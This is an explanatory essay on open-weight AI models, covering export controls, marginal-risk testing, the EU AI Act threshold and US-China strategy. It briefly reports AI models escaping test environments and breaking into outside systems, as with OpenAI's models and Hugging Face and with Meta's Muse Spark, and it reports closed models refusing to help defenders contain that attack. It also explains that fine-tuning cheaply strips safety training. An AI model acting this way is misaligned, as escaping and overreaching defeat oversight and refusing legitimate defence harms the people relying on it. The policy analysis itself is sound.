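# Open-weight AI between technical governance and state strategy

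## Open weights, hosted models and what neutral access would mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its output for each input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The best-known examples are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish such models in China, and Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have published some in the United States.

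Publishing or withholding a model used to be mostly an engineering and business decision. Both governments now treat it as a matter of national strategy, which raises the political question of whether access to AI can still depend on what a model does and how dangerous it is, or will depend on who made it and who wants it.

### Hosted, open-weight and open-source

The usual alternative to an open-weight model is hosted access. The model's weights stay on its provider's servers, and the user reaches the model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can therefore watch for misuse, refuse a customer, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, switched off two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign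 nationals, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

A developer who publishes weights gives up most of those powers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download under a licence. At the open end, users can run the model outside the developer's app or API and keep their data on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means giving it a further, much shorter round of training on their own examples.

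Open-weight and open-source mean different things, though companies and journalists often use the words interchangeably. A model is the product of training data, code and a costly training run, but many "open" releases include only the resulting weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users cannot rebuild such a model from scratch because they lack the data and code. The weights are enough for a hospital that wants a model to summarise its records, but a country that hopes to train the next version itself also needs the data and code.

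Open-weight models also have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. The developer can delete its own copy, but everyone who downloaded the model can keep it and pass it on indefinitely. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo that training by fine-tuning. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the damage. When someone finds a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the provider can repair it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a repaired version, which users may not adopt.

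### What a user needs

The file of weights is one link in a chain, and somebody can withhold each of the others too.

| Link | What it gives the user | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | The developer, or a government that forbids publication |
| Licence | Legal permission to use, alter and share the model | The developer, who sets the terms |
| Download site | A place to fetch the file | The company that runs the site, or a government with power over that company |
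| Chips | The machinery to run the model | Chipmakers, cloud companies and the governments that control their exports |
| Later versions | Better abilities and repaired faults | The developer, by keeping its next model closed, or the developer's government |

Licences have become less of an obstacle in recent years. Meinhardt and colleagues compared successive releases from the same Chinese companies and found that the terms had loosened. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Its R1, released the next month, carried the MIT licence, a short standard software licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the product largely as they please. Alibaba moved from research-only terms on some of its Qwen 2.5 models to the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence for Qwen3. Where a licence does prohibit some uses, the developer may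 struggle to enforce it, probably much more so against an army than against a company with lawyers and foreign customers. Meta's terms ruled out military use, but Özcan and colleagues recount that Chinese users allegedly put its models to military purposes anyway.

Most people download open-weight models from Hugging Face, an American company whose site held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Such a site matters most in the first days after a release, because once enough people have copies, other sites can offer the same file.

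Users also need compute, the chips and machine time required to train or run a model, every time they run one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters (here, another word for weights), according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Stored at one byte each, the weights alone take up about three terabytes of memory, so running the model requires a data centre. Those who don't own one can rent one, but they then depend again on a provider who may refuse them. Still, many providers can host the same open file, whereas only Anthropic and its partners can offer Claude. Smaller models need much less compute. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less. Compute is also very unevenly distributed.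 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

The last link, dependence on the developer for new models, is easy to overlook because a downloaded model keeps working as long as its owner has chips to run it. But it doesn't improve as other models do, and the developer decides whether and when to release a successor. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot first sold the model as a hosted service, on 23 October 2026, and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise, but for those twelve days the future leader among open-weight models was available only as a hosted model. Companies also change their minds about openness. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had argued loudly for closed models until it published its Ernie 4.5 weights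 in June 2025, and nothing prevents a company from switching from open to closed models.

### Export control in outline

Several of the links above involve export control, which is law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge pass to foreigners. The main US export controls on commercial technology are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Much of the EAR concerns dual-use items, which BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013) defines as items with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. Capable language models fit this definition fairly easily, since a model that can find a flaw in a program for someone repairing it can also find that flaw for an intruder.

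Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically, and releasing technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export", and the regulation treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa studies controlled designs in a Californian laboratory, the law treats the laboratory as having exported them to India. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses are exempt.

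Under a licence requirement, an exporter must get the government's permission before the transfer, and the government may refuse. (This export licence is unrelated to the licence a developer attaches to a model.) Most things that fall under the regulations don't need an export licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns readers not to confuse being subject to the regulations with needing a licence, which is required only where a further rule imposes the requirement, usually because of what the item is, where it is going or who will use it. BIS can also write privately to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

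These rules fit AI models awkwardly. They don't cover technology and software that someone has made available to the public with no restriction on passing it further. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, expressly includes posting on a public website. On a plain reading, if a developer posts weights for anyone to copy and share, the regulations no longer cover them. The exemption already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun, so there is precedent for adding one for model weights.

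Export law is harder to apply to hosted models. The essay in Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreigner the weights is probably a release of technology, but calls it a considerable stretch to say the same of a chat with the model, since the user sees neither weights nor source code. The Commerce Department would likely reply that a rival can copy some of the model's ability without the weights by training another model on enough of its outputs, a method called distillation. The essay finds that reply weak because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has said before that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The question remains unsettled. American export law therefore applies most clearly to weights that a company keeps private, less certainly to hosted models, and very little to weights that are already public.

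### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call for neutral access to AI can mean quite different things. From here on, "neutral access" means the most direct of these, which is access on the same terms for every user, whatever their country or their government's alliances.

Others use "neutral access" to mean a rule under which access depends on a measured property of the model, regardless of who made it or who wants it. The property might be a dangerous capability found in testing, or the amount of compute used in training, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). "Neutral" can also mean that a model's answers don't favour one side, for example on Taiwan or an American election.

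A model can be neutral in one of these ways and not in the others. DeepSeek released R1 to everyone on the same terms, but the model did not have to pass a shared technical test first, because none existed. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release. An MIT licence also has no bearing on a model's politics. China's 2023 rules for generative AI mostly concern content, so there is reason to check a Chinese model's answers however permissive its licence is.

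The order to Anthropic sorted people by nationality, although by the company's account the government was worried about methods for getting around the models' safeguards. That is a technical worry and could in principle have led to a technical test. Export rules often combine technical tests with political judgements. One American provision on foreign-built computers containing controlled American chips applies only to machines that exceed a stated peak performance and are bound for certain countries. The performance threshold is a technical test, while the choice of countries is a political judgement. Even a purely technical test leaves some room for politics, since a government that picks a threshold usually knows whose models lie above it.

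A provider could also offer a hosted model with carefully balanced answers but refuse to sell it in half the world. A test that kept a dangerous model from everyone would satisfy the first two meanings while giving nobody access.

### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models have been Chinese for some time. On 4 December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese companies ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

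A year later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured in days how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

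Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The weights had not changed in the 29 days since, so the lag had grown by 29 days. Users who depend on later versions fall further behind until one is released, and any figure for "the gap" needs a date. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, so the gap to the best models in existence could be larger. Other measurements of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period from January to May 2026.

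Open models trail by more in cybersecurity, the area that has most alarmed governments. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported for Epoch AI in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on earlier tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so Epoch AI's later and larger figure does not show that the gap has widened again. A lag of half a year gives little protection in any case. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying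 fixes that had not yet reached users.

A government that wants to keep such abilities from some users has a few months between the first closed model that has them and the first open one. After that, it can still restrict chips, licences and later versions. Who should be able to withhold these or other parts of the AI supply chain, and should the decision depend on the measured danger of the model, the interests of the state that controls the supply, or other countries' need to keep using AI when a foreign supplier or government objects?

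## The view that access should follow technical merit and measured risk

Some people think nobody should withhold a model because of who made it or who wants to use it. They want users to choose models for their quality and cost. They accept a restriction only where somebody has measured a danger, and then they want the same limit for every developer. They disagree about whether governments need such limits yet.

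### The case for open release

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a prominent statement of the case. Microsoft posted the open letter on its website on 24 July, when American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed.

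The signatories argue that a start-up or a university can build on a published model without training its own or paying a provider for every task, and can keep control of its data and anything it adds. They also argue that openness helps safety, because many outsiders can examine an open model and work on its faults, while closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar case, as Fortune (2026) reported in July: "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty." He added that the world needs closed frontier models as well.

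An incident that week helped their case. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the leading American closed models could not tell defender from attacker and refused to process the evidence, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines and did not need anyone's permission to use it this way.

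Many of the signatories profit from openness, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run models themselves. The signatories also ask for open weights partly for reasons of national strategy, arguing that these would extend American leadership. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Some supporters of open release oppose any test that a developer must pass before publishing a model. In August Fortune (2026) quoted the investor David Sacks, who dismissed a proposed testing agency as "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, would also leave the weights unrestricted, but wants companies that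 sell hosted access to police their APIs, where they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use.

Others would make release depend on measured capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban, but he would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, also wants to keep powerful chips out of China, which would make access to hardware depend on a political criterion.

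Much of this disagreement is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories say defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. The Hugging Face incident supports the signatories on cybersecurity but has little bearing on biology, where defenders can't deploy a fix overnight.

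### Marginal risk

Supporters of both positions rely on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) built its July 2024 report on open-weight models around this idea. President Biden ordered the report in 2023, and President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but people still argue in the report's terms.

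*Background*, a chapter of NTIA's report, sets three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk must be greater with published weights than with a closed model of the same kind, and greater than the risk from smaller models or other technology, such as a search engine. It must also come from future releases and add to the risk from models already in circulation, because nobody can take those back.

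Suppose 100 groups could carry out a certain attack with today's tools, and a new open model would raise that number to 103. The model's marginal risk is those three extra groups. But if ten developers each publish a model that adds three, every release looks minor while the total rises by 30. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to publish another.

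OpenAI applied this reasoning when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI trained a copy to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that the copy was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and published the original. They object that OpenAI compared the copy with "a moving target", under its own framework and with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

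NTIA also recognised that most evidence about a model's dangers appears only after its release. Watching closed models, which usually reach a capability first, is a partial remedy. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the lag between closed and open models is among the things NTIA told the government to track. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, calls this lag "our natural buffer" in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He judged in July 2026 that even Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, would have done relatively little harm as an open release. But he thinks an open model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks.

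NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights "at this time" and told the government to collect evidence and keep open the option of restricting them later. That advice was based on the models of 2024. An open model that can build working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each calls for a new assessment. Lambert's estimate is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

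### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal threshold that uses training compute as a proxy for risk. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* classes a model as general-purpose, a broad category that includes large language models, if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market, whether as a download or a hosted service, has duties under the Act, wherever they are based.

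Developers of open models need not prepare technical documentation for authorities or documentation for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. They must all still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must make the weights, architecture and usage information public. According to LexBlog, the licence must also let people obtain the model without payment, use it for any purpose, and alter and redistribute it freely, although the developer may verify users for safety. A licence that rules out military use, as Meta's did, would seem not to qualify.

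The EU AI Act's relief for open models does not cover models with systemic risk, a category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

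A developer whose model crosses the threshold, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The developer of a systemic-risk model, open or closed, must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to publish the model.

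The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The EU AI Act Newsletter lists fines, market restrictions and recall among the Commission's powers. A recall could end a hosted service in Europe but could not retrieve downloaded weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code accompanying the Act therefore directs open-weight developers towards safeguards and documentation before release.

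The compute threshold is a technical test in the sense defined earlier, since it is the same for French, American and Chinese developers. It is more doubtful that it measures danger. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, though lawmakers had based it on the technology of 2023. The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Distillation can give a model much of another's ability for far less compute, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that small models which run on ordinary machines may stay below the threshold. People who alter a model become its provider only if they use more than a third of its original training compute, which for a model at the threshold is over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most dangerous alterations need a tiny fraction of that. The Commission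 can fill some of these gaps by designating models individually, but only if it notices them.

### Graded release

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed models with several degrees of openness, each depending on evidence of safety. Government safety institutes such as Britain's AISI would work with specialists in fields like biology and chemical weapons to set risk thresholds and testing methods. Developers would assess their models by those standards before deciding how to release them.

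Developers could still release most models to everyone. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives medical data to approved applicants. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Developers would have to withhold any model they could find no safe way to release.

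Basing access on tests of what a model can do fits the danger more closely than a compute threshold does. It also requires more of the institutions involved, which would first have to agree on capability thresholds. The middle level of access, at which researchers hold the weights, is fragile too, because a single researcher could leak them to everyone and nobody could reverse the leak.

Verified access also makes the decision depend again on who wants the model. A technical test would determine whether a model is restricted, but a person or committee would then decide which researchers to trust. A biologist at a little-known university might wait longer for access than one at Oxford, even if nobody intended to discriminate by country. Özcan and colleagues accept that a sound policy may eventually leave most of the world without some models.

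### Safeguards in the chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries that restrictions push people towards suppliers nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that employees get around workplace bans, but it is weak evidence about national limits on open weights. He proposes instead to let weights circulate and put the safeguards in the chips that run them.

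The proposal builds on a design called FlexHEG, which adds a second processor to an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The added processor can enforce rules on the chip's use. It can also produce a signed statement, such as that a training run used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the model or its data. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

1. Every training run above a set amount of compute leaves a signed record of the computation and the hardware.
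2. Models at roughly the level of the current frontier run only as registered copies, which the hardware stops people from duplicating without permission.
3. The chips check in with an oversight authority at regular intervals and lose some of their capabilities if they fail to.

Gomes says these rules would not restrict how people deploy models. But the rule on registered copies would stop users from freely copying a frontier model, and open weights are open mostly because users can copy them freely. The rule on training records would also miss most attempts to remove safeguards, since by his own account these take negligible compute. He also suggests separate limits on unrecorded computing, which might help against large-scale misuse.

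The hardware is also some way off. Most existing protected environments run on general-purpose processors, and in tests that Gomes cites, AI chips were on average 12 times as fast. Chips without the new safeguards would stay in use for years. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, when governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated the old for a time.

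Gomes warns that a government able to slow or disable chips remotely might use that power against dissidents, commercial rivals or another country. He would require several parties to approve any such step and each step to be recorded in a log open to independent audit. The rules would expire unless renewed, and civil society groups would have a formal role, all under an international body. Without international agreement on these safeguards, the hardware would give whoever controlled it far more power to withhold AI than anyone has over published model weights today.

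### American risk reviews and open models

The United States has a voluntary programme under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. The programme apparently excludes open-weight models, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that it should cover them. He opposes a ban on open models but sees no reason why deciding to publish weights should exempt a company from review.

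MacCarthy's best example involves two Meta models. During cybersecurity testing, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that if the government had reason to examine the closed version, it had the same reason to examine the open one. The argument is hard to fault on technical grounds. If anything, the open version needs to be examined earlier, because Meta could not withdraw the weights once they were published.

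Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy would outlaw models that fail review, and he notes that American law can reach hosting sites and cloud companies. American officials could review an American developer's model before publication, but a Chinese developer may already have published its weights by the time they test them. A ban would then mostly affect users who obey it. Lambert adds that American defenders could end up with restricted models while attackers abroad used unrestricted ones. MacCarthy would respond by making review a condition of access to the American market and by negotiating with China.

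### Removable safeguards and the choice of test

A common objection to testing open models is that attackers may use a different model from the one tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

MacCarthy replies that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too, but this doesn't address how much easier it is with open ones. A better reply is to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. This test would apply equally to all developers, but it may lead to different verdicts on a hosted model and an equally capable open-weight one, because a provider can monitor the hosted model and nobody can monitor every copy of the other.

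Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards into five stages, from choosing the training data to monitoring after deployment. The early stages matter most for open weights because the developer controls little after release. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions evidence that filtering harmful topics out of training data prevents misuse more robustly, but describes the techniques overall as immature.

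Another difficulty is that somebody has to choose the test, and a change to it can be technically justified and still suit the companies that lobby for it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Euronews (2025) quoted the technology lobby group CCIA, which called the threshold outdated. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns of the technology's dangers, also supported a revision.

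Someone must also apply the test, and a developer that judges its own model has an interest in the result. A government whose companies compete with the developer may have one too. Lambert wants evaluators who are independent of the companies with the most money at stake. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, including in China, and thinks agreement on biological weapons may be possible.

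Politics would therefore enter any technical test, but a public test limits officials' discretion. A developer can contest a published threshold, and outsiders can check whether the Commission applies it evenly. When a government writes privately to one company, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, outsiders have much less to check. A technical test has less of this advantage if it is secret.

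### Who pays for the next model

Free models may also reduce the money available for new ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued this in a post of 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduced. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development, because they deter capital spending. He also predicted that a world dominated by open weights would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He wrote that supporters of open models had lobbied him, while he worked in government, for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

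Lambert argues that strong free models force closed developers to lower their prices, which leaves them less profit to reinvest. Investors then value those companies less, so raising money becomes harder. Lambert agrees with Ball that this will slow the development of the most advanced models but considers it a net good, since cheaper AI would spread more widely and society would have more time to prepare.

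Stout, of the International Center for Law and Economics, disputes Ball's claims about lost investment and communism. Stout argues that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that customers who switch have decided the extra quality isn't worth the price. Private companies can also supply free goods, as they do with much open-source software. Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of paid rivals and became a foundation for Android and cloud computing, where companies made money from products built on it. Stout also argues that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models remain valuable and that free models will eliminate the investment behind them.

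Both could be true if open models catch up fast enough. Suppose a closed developer spends $3 billion on training and earns an extra $500 million a month until an open model matches it. The developer needs six months to recover the cost, so if the open model arrives after three, it recovers only half. These numbers are invented, and real customers don't all switch on the day a rival catches up, but the example shows why the length of the lag matters to investors as well as security officials. Linux is also an imperfect precedent, because its contributors could improve it piece by piece without first financing an enormous training run.

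Someone still has to pay for open models, most likely companies that sell something else. Chipmakers gain when more people run models, and cloud companies gain when people rent their machines to do so. Moonshot sells hosted access to the models it gives away. Scientific American reported that it had to stop taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so this demand does not show how well its service competes with other companies running the same model. When it did publish them, its licence required high-revenue companies to make a separate agreement before reselling access, which suggests that Moonshot saw resale as a threat to its income.

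The market evidence for Ball's argument is also thin. Shares in American AI companies fell after K3's release, but lower share prices may not lead to cuts in spending. Even if spending clearly fell, Lambert's question of whether slower progress is bad would remain unanswered.

### What would count against the view

The case for release without a gate would weaken if, in controlled trials, people using an open model stripped of its safeguards got much further towards a biological or cyber attack than people using closed models, older open models and search engines. A real attack would also weaken it if investigators could show that the attackers depended on an open model and that a hosted provider would probably have stopped them.

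Basing access on measured risk would be harder to defend if testers repeatedly passed models that later proved dangerous, or if restricted weights regularly leaked. It would also be much less fair if governments raised the thresholds whenever a domestic company came close to reaching them.

The telling evidence on investment would be closed developers cutting their training budgets after losing customers specifically to open models, while open developers failed to raise enough money to make up for the cuts.

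## The view that access should serve national strategy

Many American officials and analysts think the United States should share or withhold AI according to its own interests. To them, a model's country of origin matters a great deal, though it would not matter under a technical test. Some want American open models to spread as widely as possible, so that the rest of the world builds on them. Others want to keep the best models and chips away from China for as long as they can.

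### Both policies in one plan

The Trump administration adopted both policies in *America's AI Action Plan*, which it released in July 2025. The passage on open models, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, begins with practical benefits for start-ups, businesses and researchers, similar to those in the industry's later open letter. The administration then added that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". It wanted the leading open models to rest on "American values".

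The plan lets developers decide whether to publish weights and promises a "supportive environment". That support is mostly easier access to compute for start-ups and academics, and meetings to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The passage includes no direct funding for companies to train a leading open model.

The plan's chapter on foreign policy proposes that the United States export the whole AI "stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The United States would also deny advanced compute to adversaries and threaten measures such as secondary tariffs against allies who supplied it to them instead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the plan as a turn from restriction towards promotion. In January 2025 the Biden administration had proposed rules on access to compute around the world. The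 rules angered allies, and Trump rescinded them.

The administration also wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. That goal is hard to reconcile with open weights, which adversaries can download as easily as allies can. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration already thought China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

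### The case for spreading American models

Most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to train a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, published in August 2026, they will instead adapt open models to local languages, laws and public services. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models, so a restriction meant to hold China back would help Chinese models spread. The essay argues that export controls on chipmaking equipment still delay China but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

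In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) treat open models as a source of soft power, or influence through attraction rather than force. They recommend more support for American open models, recalibrated export controls, and incentives for companies to adopt permissive licences. Such licences give other companies more reason to build on a model because they can alter and resell it without asking. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026), at the think tank CSIS, warns that America's strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

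A model can win users without being the best. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* puts Chinese models at "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. The estimate is loose and fits some models better than others. In an interview titled *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens for hosted access to Kimi K3, more than Anthropic and OpenAI charged for some versions of their flagship models.

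### From a free download to national influence

Spreading models is only worthwhile as a strategy if a country gains something when foreigners use them. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) describes how China might gain. She bases her account on Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the world with subsidised telecoms equipment. American supporters of open models hope the United States will gain in much the same way.

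Any strategic benefit from releasing a free model begins when people download it. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, according to Just Security, although a download does not necessarily lead to a product or a sale.

Developers have also gone on to build on these models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 200,000 derivative models, and Singapore's national model builds on Qwen. But a derivative can be a national project or a student's weekend experiment, so their number is a poor measure of dependence.

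In the third step, chips, software tools and trained engineers gather around the model family. Most of the evidence for this concerns suppliers. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. Huawei has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. Sharma interprets this as a deliberate effort to use Chinese models to spread Chinese hardware. It is much less clear whether foreign engineers have become attached to this combination of models and hardware.

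The fourth step is that leaving becomes hard, which mostly hasn't happened so far. Sharma herself calls today's dependence "shallow", since a ministry could still retrain its system on an American model within months. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Developers in Southeast Asia use both American and Chinese base models so that they depend on neither country.

On this view, the supplier's country would eventually collect revenue, shape technical standards and gain leverage, the ability to change another country's conduct by threatening to withhold something it depends on. Nobody has yet shown this for open weights. Sharma argues it from Huawei's history, but accepts that no one can embargo a downloaded file or physically remove it like a radio. She thinks countries would depend on the supplier for the next release. In her clearest example, the United States exerted leverage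 without withholding weights. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that people will adopt the best models whatever their country of origin, so good American models could win users back. If that is right, users could leave just as easily when a better Chinese model appeared. This weakens the argument for competing, because a lead in adoption is less valuable when rivals can easily catch up.

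An earlier Just Security essay, *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* (2025), warned against overestimating open models as instruments of power. It argued that they work alongside trade, investment and alliances, and that a government preoccupied with using them to win might neglect safety.

### The case for withholding

Dario Amodei's July post for Anthropic gives the main security argument. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

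Amodei would withhold from China the powerful chips needed to train models and the equipment to make those chips. He relies on scaling laws, the regular pattern in which models improve as developers use more compute. China's factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he concludes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

Distillation partly gets around this barrier because it needs far less compute. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. McGuire agrees that distillation replaces only part of the training process. The United States probably can't stop it entirely, so he would cut off compute to make the rest of the process as hard as possible.

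Chips also matter after training, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3 needs specialised chips to run, and McGuire says that American firms make almost all of them. But controls on data-centre chips would do little to limit the use of open-weight models that run locally. Foreign Affairs' *China's AI Heist* calls these models a new front in the competition between the two countries, since people can now use capable models on laptops and phones without a central provider.

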